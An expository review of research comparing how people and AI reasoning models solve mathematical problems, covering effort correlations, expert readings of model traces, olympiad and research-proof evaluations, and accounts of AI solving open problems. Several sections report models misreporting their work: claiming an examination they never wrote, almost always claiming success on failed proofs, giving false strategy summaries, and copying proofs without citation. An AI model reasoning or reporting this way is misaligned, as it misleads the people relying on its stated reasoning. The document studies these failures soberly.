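The psychologist Dujmović raised a similar objection, comparing people and reasoning models to birds and cars. According to Hu and Wang, de Varda and colleagues replied that their claim was that effort varies regularly with difficulty, not that people and models share an algorithm, and they agreed that more evidence was needed. Neither side claims that the correlations establish that people and models reason in similar ways.

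The correlation with human times seems to reflect more than imitation of human writing. Hu and Wang describe an earlier experiment by Hu and colleagues on models trained to copy the traces of other reasoning models. The copies still wrote long traces of the same form, but their average correlation with human times was 0.34, compared with 0.64 for the models they had learned from. If the correlation came from the style of the text, copying the text should have preserved more of it.

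Hu and Wang also looked at arithmetic, using two sizes of OpenAI's gpt-oss. They compared problems with and without carrying, with two or three numbers, with one or two digits, and with addition or subtraction. The harder kind produced longer traces in 47 of 48 comparisons. Carrying slowed people reliably when the problem was in digits but not when it was in words, and the larger model's traces showed the same pattern. This pattern is more informative than a single correlation because carrying is a step in a particular procedure, which someone who remembered the sum would not need. But sums that involve carrying also tend to have larger digits, so they may be harder for other reasons.

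### When an attempt is failing

Two solvers can find the same problems hard and still behave differently when they get stuck. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, reanalysed de Varda and colleagues' data to compare successful and failed attempts at the same problem. The main test used 400 grid puzzles, with 4,091 human attempts. Models wrote longer traces on the puzzles that took people longer, although the correlations were weak (0.16 to 0.30).

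On any given puzzle, people's successful attempts took about 27% longer than their failed ones, whereas the models' failed attempts had longer traces than their successful ones. Some people who failed seem to have given up early. In the fastest quarter of failed attempts, people typically made 16 changes to the grid, compared with 79 in the slowest quarter. The models' failed traces also contained more expressions such as "wait" and "hmm" than successful traces of similar length, though readers may take these words as signs of careful reconsideration.

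Each model tried each puzzle only once, so Wang compared models that solved a puzzle with models that did not, rather than repeated attempts by one model. People and models also differed in another way on a task about relations between objects, where longer attempts were more often successful in both groups when Wang analysed them separately. The arithmetic problems, the part of the data closest to mathematics, give no information about how people and models differ when they are stuck, because the reasoning models solved nearly all of them and left too few failures to study.

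Shared errors can also suggest a shared method, since Marr argued that different algorithms tend to fail in different ways. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, Arthur (2026) studied problems that ask for the best explanation of some facts. Models again put more effort into the problems that took people more effort, and people and models tended to make similar errors. The match in effort improved when the software let a model explore several lines of reasoning. Similar errors are better evidence of a shared method than similar effort alone, but models could also have learned common human mistakes from their training text.

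### Mathematicians and hard problems

None of these studies compared professional mathematicians with models on hard mathematical problems. The two large think-aloud studies recruited members of the public and used problems at the level of word problems and arithmetic. Carlson and Bloom recorded mathematicians, and Tabatabaeian and colleagues filmed others working on Putnam problems, but neither study included models. Contestants and models attempt the same hard problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but graders see only the finished proofs, not the reasoning that led to them.

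Researchers could give the blackboard problems to a reasoning model and look for the same false starts and changes of direction. They would need its raw trace, which the companies with the strongest models do not release. Solutions to past Putnam problems are also widely published, so a model might reproduce a proof from its training data that the mathematicians had to find. New problems would avoid this, but they would have to be hard enough that both mathematicians and models sometimes fail, or the comparison would have the same problem as Wang's did with arithmetic.

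## Mathematicians' readings of model traces on competition and benchmark problems

A mathematician can judge how a model reasons by reading its trace, even without a record of a person working on the same problem. In 2025 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tests AI models, asked fourteen mathematicians to judge the reasoning in 29 raw traces from o3-mini-high, OpenAI's o3-mini set to reason at length.

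The problems came from FrontierMath, a collection of new problems. Its first three tiers range from undergraduate to research level, according to Scientific American. Each problem has an answer, such as a number or a formula, that a program can check and that is meant to be impossible to guess.

OpenAI ran the evaluation on part of FrontierMath with its own software, then sent 29 of the traces to Epoch AI, which had neither the software nor the other traces. Thirteen of the 29 traces ended in a correct answer, but that doesn't mean the model could solve 45% of FrontierMath, and these traces may not be typical of its reasoning.

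### Well read, curious and imprecise

The mathematicians agreed that the model had broad knowledge of mathematics. They gave about two-thirds of the traces at least 3 out of 5 for bringing in relevant results, and generally found the model decent at this even when a problem's author had deliberately hidden which techniques were needed. But about 75% of the traces contained hallucinations (false details stated as fact), often misremembered terms and formulas. One mathematician noticed that the model would name the right formula and then write "(…)" where it could not fill in the details. The model also tried to fetch information from web addresses that did not exist.

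The readers also rated how far each correct trace had solved the problem in the intended way. In one case the model noticed a pattern, made a correct conjecture, and used it to get the right answer without trying to prove it. Epoch AI calls this "cheesing". In the earlier problem about *n*² + 21, for example, someone who tests *n* = 1 to 10 finds both solutions, 2 and 10, and correctly answers that there are two, but has no reason to rule out larger ones. More than half of the 13 correct traces got the top score of 5, which meant no cheesing, but a substantial minority involved some.

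Only three of the 16 traces with wrong answers came very close. One was on a problem about partitions, the ways of writing a whole number as a sum. The model needed only to add up a list of values it could already calculate, and the problem's author was impressed despite the wrong answer.

Finally, the mathematicians rated how human-like the reasoning was, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (indistinguishable from a human mathematician). The ratings varied by both mathematician and trace. This spread matters more than the average, because a middling average could mean that every trace was somewhat human-like, or that some were very human-like and others were not at all.

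The written comments help explain the spread. One mathematician called the model a "vibes-based inductive reasoner" with a mathematician's curiosity, and said it looked for easy experiments that might help it make progress on the problem. Another observed that it readily calculated or wrote code. The model's language was informal, with rough first formulations and neglected special cases, which would be normal at a blackboard but out of place in a paper.

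One mathematician reported that after these first experiments the model tried a few favourite ideas and made no real progress once they ran out. The mathematician would have expected a professional in the field to try more creative approaches, even ones that failed. Another compared the model to a keen graduate student who can name many results and authors but has not absorbed them deeply enough to extend them. Some traces ended in a loop of statements that the work was finished, with occasional expressions of doubt and recalculations of the same arithmetic. DeepSeek-R1's rumination over the round table was similar.

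Several of these comparisons were with students rather than mathematicians. One reader compared the wordiness to that of a talkative student in an oral exam. Two readers could therefore describe a trace the same way but rate it differently, if one asked whether a person might have written it and the other whether a professional mathematician would have.

### Right answers from bad steps

A program that checks only the final answer cannot detect cheesing. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for a more serious version of it, in which a model reaches the right answer through a clearly illogical step that it presents as sound. They used 215 problems from past Putnam competitions, leaving out those with easily guessed answers such as yes or no.

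The researchers kept only responses with correct answers, since a bad step in a wrong solution is more likely to be an ordinary mistake. A language model then identified the steps that the written argument depended on. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered eight yes-or-no questions about each of these steps, including whether it was obviously invalid and whether the model later took it back. The researchers reviewed every flagged response by hand.

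One of their examples comes from the 2024 competition, which asked for which positive integers *n* there are positive integers *a*, *b* and *c* with

2*a*ⁿ + 3*b*ⁿ = 4*c*ⁿ

The answer is *n* = 1 only. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its reasoning mode off, found a solution for *n* = 1 and tried one set of values for *n* = 2, which failed. It then wrote that "careful examination of the constraints" had shown there were no solutions for any larger *n*, but the text contains no such examination.

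The missing proof is short. If *n* is 3 or more, *b* must be even, because the other two terms are even. Then 2*a*ⁿ is a multiple of 4, so *a* is even too, and 4*c*ⁿ is a multiple of 8, so *c* is even. Halving all three gives a smaller solution, and positive integers can't be halved forever. For *n* = 2, the same argument works with division by 3. A reader who knows this proof can see that the model skipped the whole difficulty of the problem, though an automatic checker would give its answer full credit.

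The next table gives the results for two pairs of models. The numbers of responses with shortcuts follow from the percentages in the paper.

| Model | Correct answers | With an illogical shortcut | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning off | 69 | 13 | 18.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning on | 114 | 5 | 4.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (not a reasoning model) | 81 | 3 | 3.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 172 | 2 | 1.2% |

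Arcuschin and colleagues report the same difference for two Alibaba models, with 8.7% for the ordinary model and 2.4% for the reasoning model, QwQ. However, these percentages do not match the paper's counts. QwQ had 115 correct answers and the ordinary model had 41, but 8.7% is 10 out of 115 and 2.4% is 1 out of 41. The two rates may have been swapped, in which case reasoning models did better for two of the three companies. Most of the percentages are also based on very few responses.

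The shortcuts also appeared on the 2024 competition, which took place after the models' training data ended, so they can't be fully explained by models memorising answers and writing weak arguments to go with them. When the researchers generated new responses to problems that had produced a shortcut, 65% contained one again, which suggests the shortcuts were not random slips either.

The stronger models also classified the same steps as illogical when the researchers asked about them in a separate conversation. Arcuschin and colleagues take this as evidence that the models were aware of the errors, and hence that the text misrepresents how they reached their answers. The first inference is doubtful, since students often miss a gap in their own proof that they would see in someone else's. The experiment shows that a model can describe an examination it never wrote out, but it is weaker evidence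 about what computation took place instead.

### From failed proofs to gold medals

Graders who require a proof can catch such shortcuts. For *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) gave reasoning models the six problems of the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) within hours of their release in March 2025. Each of the four judges had been on a national IMO team or reached the last stage of selection for one. Two judges independently marked each solution out of 7, with partial credit. The judges read only the finished solutions, not the traces.

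The study eventually covered eleven models, with four attempts at each problem. The best, an updated DeepSeek-R1, averaged 12.6 points out of 42. o3-mini-high, which one of Epoch AI's readers had credited with a "mathematician-like sense of curiosity", averaged 0.9. Only one of the 168 solutions from the seven lowest-scoring models earned full marks.

The four highest-scoring models were among those that the judges marked later and not fully anonymously, and three of the four were released after the problems became public. These differences could have raised their scores, but even those scores were low.

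The judges recorded the first serious error in each failed solution. Faulty logic was the most common kind. Models often assumed that a pattern in small cases would continue, and o3-mini-high frequently called an essential step "trivial" and left it out. Most models also tried the same wrong approach in all four attempts. Petrov and colleagues point out that people usually know when they have failed to solve a problem, but the models almost always claimed success. The only notable exceptions were two attempts in which OpenAI's o3 said it could not give a rigorous solution.

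Some errors seemed to come from training on problems with short answers. In one solution, QwQ correctly found that every even number satisfied the problem's conditions, but it gave only 2 as its final answer. It put the 2 in a box, a format that training programs use to locate the answer they grade for reward.

These results are now out of date. Four months later, experimental models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI achieved gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad. OpenAI's model, which the company describes as a general-purpose reasoning model, wrote its proofs in very terse prose. The best models then available to the public still scored slightly under 40% on the same problems, according to *MathArena* (2025). Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the medals revealed little about new abilities, because the five problems that both models solved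 were no harder than others AI could already solve, and the sixth was far harder. Still, the scores showed that the failure at the USAMO was not a fixed limit of models that write proofs in ordinary language.

GPT-5.4 scored 95% on the 2026 USAMO, according to Enterprise DNA. This figure is not directly comparable with 2025 scores, because a jury of three language models marked the solutions. Petrov and colleagues had tested language models as judges a year earlier, and o3-mini-high gave its own solutions an average of 19.5 points, while human judges gave them 0.9. Newer models may be much better judges, and using three of them reduces the effect of any one model favouring its own work. But the best evidence that models can now write difficult proofs comes from tests with human referees.

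### Which weaknesses remain

First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, tests AI systems on solved research problems whose solutions have not yet been published. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the June 2026 round, in which two or three of 30 expert referees read each solution without knowing which system had produced it. The best system, ProofCouncil, is a harness, or software that calls language models many times and has them check one another's work. It solved six of the ten problems.

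In October, First Proof (2026) reported that a new version of ProofCouncil had solved nine of ten new problems, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had solved seven on its own. Every problem had a correct solution from at least one system. In 2025, Epoch AI's readers had found that one of the main weaknesses was using a conjecture without proving it. This is therefore no longer a general limit, at least for problems with human proofs of at most 12 pages.

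At least one system has also become less likely to claim success when it fails. The October round gave wrong solutions negative scores, so submitting nothing was better than submitting a wrong solution. According to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), Anthropic's entry declined to answer five problems and got three of the other five right.

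Epoch AI thought a lack of creativity and deep understanding was arguably the biggest limitation its readers had found, and it is harder to tell whether models have overcome it. In the June round, one system solved a problem about random processes with an approach that differed from the human proof and impressed the referees. Before the test, the geometer Richard Schwartz said he would be "wildly impressed" by a correct solution to another problem that did not resemble his own. Three systems solved it, but all of them adapted a proof he had already published for a similar problem. Some solutions copied his phrases and even his labels without citing the paper.

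A third problem was to determine when a certain inequality about weighted sums of coin tosses holds. ProofCouncil proved it for a family of cases that seemed to be new. But it missed the problem's connection to a well-known conjecture, and the mathematicians who set the problem considered that connection their main idea. Anyone who made it could have used a published result to settle many more cases.

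Lauren Williams, one of First Proof's organisers, told Castelvecchi that the problems no system solved in June tended to be further from the existing literature. Johannes Schmitt of the ProofCouncil team thought the systems had in some cases lacked one critical, unexpected idea. A system's knowledge of the literature can also replace the reasoning a problem's author intended. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* describes a solution that seemed to avoid much of the intended work by relying on a 2011 preprint the problem's author didn't know about.

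Models have improved at citing sources but still often do it inadequately. In October, the referees judged the citations adequate in only 4 of GPT-6 Astra's 10 solutions, and in 7 of ProofCouncil's. Solutions were also still imprecise in June, when Abouzaid and colleagues found that they tended to treat routine steps in great detail and pass quickly over the hardest ones. Human authors usually do the opposite, because expert readers need the most help with the hard steps.

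The referees also saw a proof that included a summary of its own strategy. The technical argument was correct, but one referee called the summary "at best misleading and at worst simply a false description".

These tests don't show whether newer models still fall into loops of self-doubt, because the referees graded finished proofs. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities*, a 2025 report that the model's developer paid for, found that Grok 4 still tended to use long, low-level calculation. Petrov and colleagues had seen a similar pattern at the USAMO, where all nine correct solutions to the geometry problem used algebra and none used a geometric insight.

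### What expert readers can and cannot judge

Expert reading works best for judging whether an argument is correct. On one problem in First Proof's June round, one referee called a solution essentially flawless and another asked for minor revisions, but both agreed that the mathematics was correct. Experts can also notice when an argument is missing its key idea, which counting sentence labels would not reveal.

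Checking the models' solutions is slow. The Harvard Mathematics Department says some solutions in First Proof's informal first round were nearly impossible to vet. According to Harvard FAS, the organisers considered the difficulty of checking solutions a main finding of the June round.

Judgements of human-likeness are less reliable because no proof can settle them. Epoch AI's sample was also small. About 22 of the 29 traces contained hallucinations, and even if the 29 were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 88%. Only 13 traces were correct, so changing two or three ratings would noticeably change the estimate of how often the model guessed.

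The mathematicians also knew that a machine had written the traces, which could have biased their readings. A reader may see a list of half-remembered theorems as brainstorming when it comes from a colleague but as regurgitation when it comes from a model. Readers could also be too generous because signs of curiosity in a model's trace surprise them. First Proof's referees knew that an AI system had written each solution they read, but not which one. Human solutions went through a separate round of refereeing.

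The most serious gap in the Epoch AI survey is that it included no human traces. A score of 5 meant that a trace was indistinguishable from a mathematician's reasoning, but readers never had to tell the two apart. An average of 3 for the model's traces, for example, would look very human if the same readers had given transcripts of mathematicians thinking aloud an average of 3.2, but not if they had given them 4.8.

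Without such transcripts, readers have to compare a trace with polished papers or with their memories of their own thinking, which Nisbett and Wilson gave good reasons to distrust. Epoch AI acknowledges that nobody hears a person's complete train of thought and that people may be quite neurotic in private too, though it doubts that they would repeat themselves as the model did. A fair test would mix human transcripts with model traces, put them in the same format, and ask readers to rate them and guess which were human. Without a shared format, readers could easily tell a spoken transcript with pauses from a typed trace with formulas, whatever the reasoning was like.

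Even a perfect score on such a test would show only that the text resembled a mathematician's. Epoch AI did not examine whether o3-mini-high's traces were faithful, and reading them could not have settled the question. Arcuschin and colleagues conclude that a chain of thought is more useful for finding reasons to reject an answer than for certifying one. The same applies to expert readings. A mathematician who finds an unproved conjecture in a trace has found a real gap in the argument, but a trace with no visible gaps may still omit what determined the answer.

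Nobody can repeat the survey on the strongest current models without their developers' help. Mathematicians who commented on OpenAI's unit distance result had only a rewritten version of the model's reasoning. When OpenAI released preprints on 372 open problems in October 2026, it provided what it called "reasoning traces" for ten of them. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer object to this name in *On mass-produced math* (2026) because the texts are compressed summaries of what the model tried.

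## Records of how AI solved open research problems

An open problem has no published solution for a model to repeat, so a record of how a model solved one is AI's closest equivalent to Poincaré's account of his discovery at Coutances. Such records began to appear in 2026. The companies that built the models, or people who work for them, wrote or edited nearly all of these records, which range from a few sentences to a long summary of the model's working. The fullest record concerns the unit distance problem, because nine mathematicians read the model's proof and published their comments on it.

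### Erdős's grid

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Five points can have at most seven such pairs. The exact maximum soon becomes too hard to find as *n* increases, so mathematicians study how fast it grows. A row of points spaced one unit apart has *n* − 1 such pairs, and a square grid with the same spacing has about 2*n*.

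Erdős did better by making the grid finer. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's math breakthrough played to AI's strengths* explains why this works using the Pythagorean theorem. If the spacing is 1/5, a point 3 steps across and 4 steps up is √(3² + 4²)/5 = 1 unit away. So is a point 5 steps along the same row. Counting all directions, each point inside the grid has 12 neighbours at distance 1 instead of 4. In general, if the spacing is 1/√*m*, the number of neighbours equals the number of ways to write *m* as a sum of two squares, counting different signs and orders separately.

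| *m* | Prime factors | Sums of two squares | Neighbours at distance 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 1² + 2² | 8 |
| 65 | 5 × 13 | 1² + 8², 4² + 7² | 16 |
| 1,105 | 5 × 13 × 17 | 4² + 33², 9² + 32², 12² + 31², 23² + 24² | 32 |

Each row adds a prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, and each such prime doubles the count. These primes factorise using *i*, the square root of −1. For example, 5 = (2 + *i*)(2 − *i*) and 13 = (3 + 2*i*)(3 − 2*i*). Multiplying one factor of 5 by one factor of 13 gives a way to write 65 as a sum of two squares. The product (2 + *i*)(3 + 2*i*) is 4 + 7*i*, which gives 4² + 7², and (2 + *i*)(3 − 2*i*) is 8 − *i*, which gives 8² + 1². Each prime adds a choice between two factors, so *k* primes give 2ᵏ products. Multiplying each product by 1, −1, *i* or −*i* brings the total to 4 × 2ᵏ.

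However, a larger *m* needs a larger grid, or many of the neighbours fall outside it. In a 16 × 16 grid, a spacing of 1/√65 gives 912 pairs, while 1/5 gives 976. A grid that makes good use of *m* needs at least roughly *m* points, so going from 65 to 1,105 doubles the neighbours but multiplies the points needed by 17. The next doubling costs a factor of 29, and the ones after that cost 37 and 41. Because the doublings keep getting more expensive, the number of pairs in Erdős's grids grows only like

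*n*^(1 + *C* / log log *n*)

for some constant *C*. The fraction in the exponent shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so this eventually falls below *n*^1.01, *n*^1.001 and every other fixed power above 1. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better. The best proven upper limit, about *n*^(4/3), dates from 1984 and left plenty of room for him to be wrong.

### The same primes in larger number fields

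OpenAI was testing a general-purpose reasoning model on a collection of Erdős's problems when the model disproved the conjecture. It proved that, for infinitely many values of *n*, some arrangement has at least *n*^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. The proof did not give a value for δ, but the Princeton mathematician Will Sawin soon showed that 0.014 works.

The number of pairs per point grows as a fixed power of *n* only if each doubling multiplies the number of points needed by no more than a fixed factor. If every doubling required 17 times as many points, for instance, *n* points would have about *n*^1.24 pairs. Erdős's grid cannot keep the factor below a fixed limit because there are only so many primes below any given size. The model replaced the numbers *a* + *bi* with numbers from more complicated number systems.

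A number field consists of the ordinary fractions, the roots of some polynomial, and everything made from them by arithmetic. Its degree is the number of fractions needed to specify one element. The numbers *a* + *bi*, with *a* and *b* fractions, form a field of degree 2. In that field, 5 splits into one pair of factors, which gives one either-or choice. In a suitable field of degree 2*f*, 5 splits into *f* pairs of factors, all of the same size, which give *f* choices. (Strictly, these factors are prime ideals, which replace primes in fields where ordinary factorisation fails.) A fixed set of primes can therefore give any number of choices if the degree of the field keeps growing.

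Elements of such a field form a grid in a space of 2*f* dimensions, and the model projected part of this grid onto the plane. Alon, Bloom and colleagues, in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, give a shortened version of the proof. Leaving aside a factor of 2, they show that there are at least *A*ᶠ pairs and at most *B*ᶠ points, where *A* is larger than *B* and neither depends on *f*. Then

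log(pairs) / log(points) ≥ log *A* / log *B* > 1

however large *f* becomes. Two things could spoil this. Some of the choices may not correspond to an actual number in the field, and the grid may become too sparse as the degree rises. The proof controls both with an infinite sequence of fields called a class field tower, a kind of object that Golod and Shafarevich had shown to exist in the 1960s. Number theorists knew these towers well but had not expected them to say anything about distances in the plane. The worked example in the shortened proof uses the single prime 101 and gets an exponent of only 1 + 6.24 × 10⁻³⁸, but any fixed excess over 1 is enough to refute Erdős.

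Shankar, one of the nine mathematicians, calls the proof very "human", though extremely ingenious. Erdős had fixed the field and varied the primes, and the model did the reverse. Shankar notes that number theorists in his area often make this switch, though rarely with a tower of fields. He is describing the finished proof, which could look human however the model found it.

### A chain of thought rewritten after the event

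OpenAI published a rewritten summary of the model's chain of thought, not a raw trace like those in the Epoch AI survey. Alon and colleagues state that the model generated the proof's mathematics "in one shot" and that people then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to improve its exposition.

Shankar gives the most detailed description of the text. He noted that most of the model's thoughts were attempts to construct a counterexample, although nearly everyone believed the conjecture. The model went quickly through ideas from many parts of mathematics. It then reached the crucial idea in a paragraph beginning "Suppose optimistically that" and worked quite methodically from there towards the proof. Shankar infers that the model has some combination of good intuition, a willingness to try long shots and a tendency to attempt constructions.

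Another passage shows one way number fields entered. According to this passage, the best arrangements can in principle always use algebraic numbers, the kind that number fields contain, though possibly of enormous degree, and that degree may be "not just an annoyance but a source of possible counterexamples". Alon had similarly observed that such geometric problems are closely tied to number theory.

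In Schoenfeld's terms, this is a long stretch of exploration followed by analysis and implementation. The crucial paragraph also uses a familiar method, in which mathematicians assume that something convenient is true, see what would follow, and only then try to prove the assumption. Judging by the summary, the AI's reasoning is structurally similar to that of mathematicians.

But the summary was rewritten from the raw trace after the outcome was known, so it is more like a recollection than a think-aloud protocol. If the model returned to one failed idea forty times, much as DeepSeek-R1 kept returning to its seating plans, the summary might mention the idea once and give the impression that the model quickly moved on. The model may also have found the crucial idea earlier and dropped it without the summary showing this. The summary could even misrepresent the share of effort spent on counterexamples,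 because failed attempts to prove a false conjecture are an obvious thing to cut.

The summary of the chain of thought probably preserves at least some of the original working. The original proof used 3-towers, and the mathematicians could not see why, since 2-towers would have been a little simpler. One line of the summary mentions possible "nuisances" with 2-towers, a detail that a rewriter who wanted only a good story would have had little reason to keep.

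The proof contains similar evidence. The model used many different primes and had to balance their number against the sparseness of the grid. After reading the proof, Sawin saw that a single prime was enough. A result that Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna published in 2021 would also have made the balancing unnecessary, and the model's proof already contained a weaker version of their argument. The model found a method that worked but missed easier ones closely related to it, as mathematicians also do in first drafts.

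### How people missed the construction

Sawin explains why the obvious generalisation of Erdős's grid looks hopeless. The natural way to replace the numbers *a* + *bi* with those of another number field is to fix one field and take more and more points from it. Sawin's calculation shows that every choice of field gives exactly Erdős's bound again, so it gives no reason to try a sequence of fields. The improvement appears only when the size of the points stays fixed and the degree of the field grows.

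Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto had looked for a counterexample. At Boris Alexeev's suggestion, he considered families of fields whose degree stayed bounded. He also thought of increasing the degree, but he describes that as "a very scary dynamic" that takes a lot of time and often fails. There were too many ways to set up the construction, and he would have had little intuition for deciding how large the primes should be, how large a region to take points from, and how completely the primes should break up.

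These accounts complicate Schoenfeld's view that experts know when to drop an idea. Tsimerman's decision to drop one was sensible, but it led him away from the answer. Someone classifying the model's persistence without knowing how the attempt ended might have compared it to the persistence of Schoenfeld's students.

Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, lists four things that a person would have needed in order to find the construction. They had to

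- spend significant time on the unit distance problem,
- try seriously to disprove the conjecture, although Erdős had often said he believed it,
- think that other number fields were worth a long effort, and
- know enough class field theory to recognise that existing results could finish the job.

Only the last of these is a matter of mathematical knowledge. The second and third are mostly decisions about how to spend one's time, and a bad decision matters much less when a company is running a model on a list of problems than when a mathematician is doing the work. Bloom attributes the success to superhuman patience and familiarity with a vast amount of technical machinery. Daniel Litt, who checked the proof for OpenAI, draws the uncomfortable lesson that mathematicians may have left such problems unsolved because they settled on a wrong belief or specialised too narrowly.

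Melanie Matchett Wood believes the experts who studied the model's solution would have found a counterexample themselves if someone had assembled them a month earlier to look for one, and they had spent as long on it as they later spent on the solution. But nobody had a reason to assemble them. Her claim can't be tested now, and it assumes the experts would have been told to look for a counterexample rather than a proof. Tsimerman warns that it is always tempting to call a completed proof obvious. Knowing that something is possible does help, though. Bloom told New Scientist that it makes people willing to try a bit harder, and he, Sawin and colleagues went on to use similar techniques on another of Erdős's conjectures.

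Wood also notes that the model's paper did not properly cite closely related work. When a human author leaves out such work, colleagues assume that the author did not know it and had the idea independently, but this is not a safe assumption for a model trained on much of the literature. Victor Wang thinks the chain of thought indicates that the model probably used the work of Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna. If so, the parts of the proof came from published papers, and the model's contribution was connecting them to a problem in geometry.

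### Difficulty measured in hints

Tim Gowers, a Fields medallist who leads a group in automatic theorem proving at Cambridge, proposes a way to measure how hard such a discovery is. His group calls the idea "Kolmogorov complexity modulo experts". The difficulty of a proof is roughly the length of the shortest set of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. Anything experts already know adds nothing to this length.

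Hints can be written as strings of zeros and ones. An expert with no hint could in principle try every string of length *k*, and there are 2ᵏ of these, so Gowers suggests measuring difficulty by something like

2ᵏ + *t*

where *k* is the length of the hint and *t* is the time the expert then needs to finish the proof. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two proofs each take 1,000 units of time after the hint. If one needs a 10-bit hint, its difficulty is 1,024 + 1,000 = 2,024. If the other needs 30 bits, its difficulty is more than a billion. A longer hint may reduce *t*, so the measure looks for the best trade between the two.

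For the unit distance problem, Gowers imagines a hint that starts with "look for a counterexample". He thinks this opening should count for more than one bit because it would have surprised people, although a book of standard hints might need only one bit to distinguish it from "look for a proof". Gowers had thought a little about the problem and had never considered that the conjecture might be false. If experts had put the chance of that at one in sixteen, for example, the opening would be worth log₂ 16 = 4 bits.

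Gowers's second hint is to generalise the best known construction, as Pólya might have advised. The third, which came from Sawin, is to try number fields of increasing degree while keeping the prime ideals bounded. Sawin told him that this hint would have helped a great deal without making the rest routine. Gowers stresses that he is "speculating wildly", but he guesses that the whole sequence of hints is fairly short, even after allowing for surprise. He suspects that Guth and Katz's proof on a related problem about distances would need a much longer sequence, because it brought in several unexpected ideas.

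Understanding AI reports two later results that fit his guess. Xiao Ma, a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Michigan, found that GPT-5.5, which was already public, could also disprove the conjecture if he gave it a small hint. A chart from OpenAI shows that the original model succeeded without hints only about half the time, even with the largest token allowance. The hint seems to have replaced much of the search. But Ma already knew the answer when he wrote the hint, and choosing a useful one is much of the difficulty.

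The measure can also help compare how models and people search for proofs. Given enough tokens, a model that tried hints almost at random could still find a proof that needs only a short hint sequence, but it would be hopeless at proofs that need a long one. Gowers saw no obvious signs in the chain of thought that the model explored possible hints much less efficiently than people. He adds, however, that a lot of "actual thought" may go on behind each step the model writes, so the text may not show all of the model's computation. A published summary may also omit some of what the model wrote.

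Gowers at first believed that the model had proved the conjecture. He was relieved to learn that it had found a disproof, because he could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying lots of things and getting lucky. Even so, he bet that AI would soon solve many problems that nobody could dismiss as easier than expected.

### Ten summaries for 372 problems

OpenAI released even less of the original working with its next large set of results. In the summer of 2026 the company published solutions to ten problems and said there had been no progress on the main result of any of them for at least a decade. Willison (2026) describes an accompanying document in which the model "reconstructs how the proof came together" from traces that OpenAI kept private. OpenAI did not publish the prompts either. According to the OpenAI statement in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves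 Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, people and the same model then prepared the manuscripts together.

This kind of reconstruction can help people learn the mathematics, but as evidence of how the model reasoned, it has the same weakness that Nisbett and Wilson found in people's explanations of their own thinking. The model did have its old traces to consult, but readers who can't see them can't tell which parts of the document follow the traces and which fill gaps.

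On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. Leech and colleagues report that the company claims full solutions to 63% of the problems and solutions to special cases of another 27%. By 10 October, 42% had a complete computer-checked proof, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs, and 14 others had needed repairs, which is normal at the frontier of mathematics. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) repeats the company's statement that most results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. A typical result took about as much computing as three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro use, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate at 1 to 20 million tokens.

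These facts give a rough outline of the process. One agent working from one prompt leaves little room for a mathematician to steer, and three hours of computing rules out the very large teams of agents that OpenAI had used on some earlier problems. But OpenAI published prompts and summaries of the attempts for only ten of the 372 problems. The other papers contain only finished arguments.

The release weakens the explanation that the unit distance result came from models being good mainly at finding counterexamples by trying many things. In that case, we would expect most of the results to be counterexamples, but only 78 of the 372 (21%) are. Most of the rest prove or disprove general statements. One of the strongest results concerns the zeta function, whose zeros govern how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The model proved that none of these zeros has a real part above 7/8, whereas earlier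 mathematicians had excluded only a narrowing sliver. The 199-page paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods of comparison compatible, so this result also combines known ideas. The most interesting result is also one of the worst documented, since OpenAI says it did not come from the standard procedure. Leech and colleagues infer that it used far more computing than the others.

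### Three sentences on 3-SAT

3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether any assignment of true or false to *n* variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three variables, such as "*a* is true, or *b* is false, or *c* is true". Trying every assignment takes 2ⁿ steps. Computer scientists had long relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that no algorithm can avoid this exponential growth. *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) refuted the hypothesis with an algorithm whose exponent becomes negligible compared with *n* as *n* grows. An exponent of √*n* would qualify, for example, and would mean 2¹⁰⁰ steps for 10,000 variables instead of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰.

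Anthropic gives the history of this discovery in a three-sentence provenance statement. An internal research version of Claude found the core algorithm on 16 October, using 14 million output tokens and no human input. Researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation. Anthropic adds that an OpenAI model had independently obtained a similar result at about the same time.

At the common rough rate of three-quarters of a word per token, 14 million tokens is about ten million words. The statement includes none of that text, nor the prompt, and does not specify whether the total includes failed attempts. The bibliography gives a few clues about the ideas involved. Its 92 entries include work on the complexity of tensors, which are many-dimensional tables of numbers, and several works on the octonions, an eight-dimensional number system. But authors also add references while writing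 up their results, so the list does not show which ideas came first or what prompted them.

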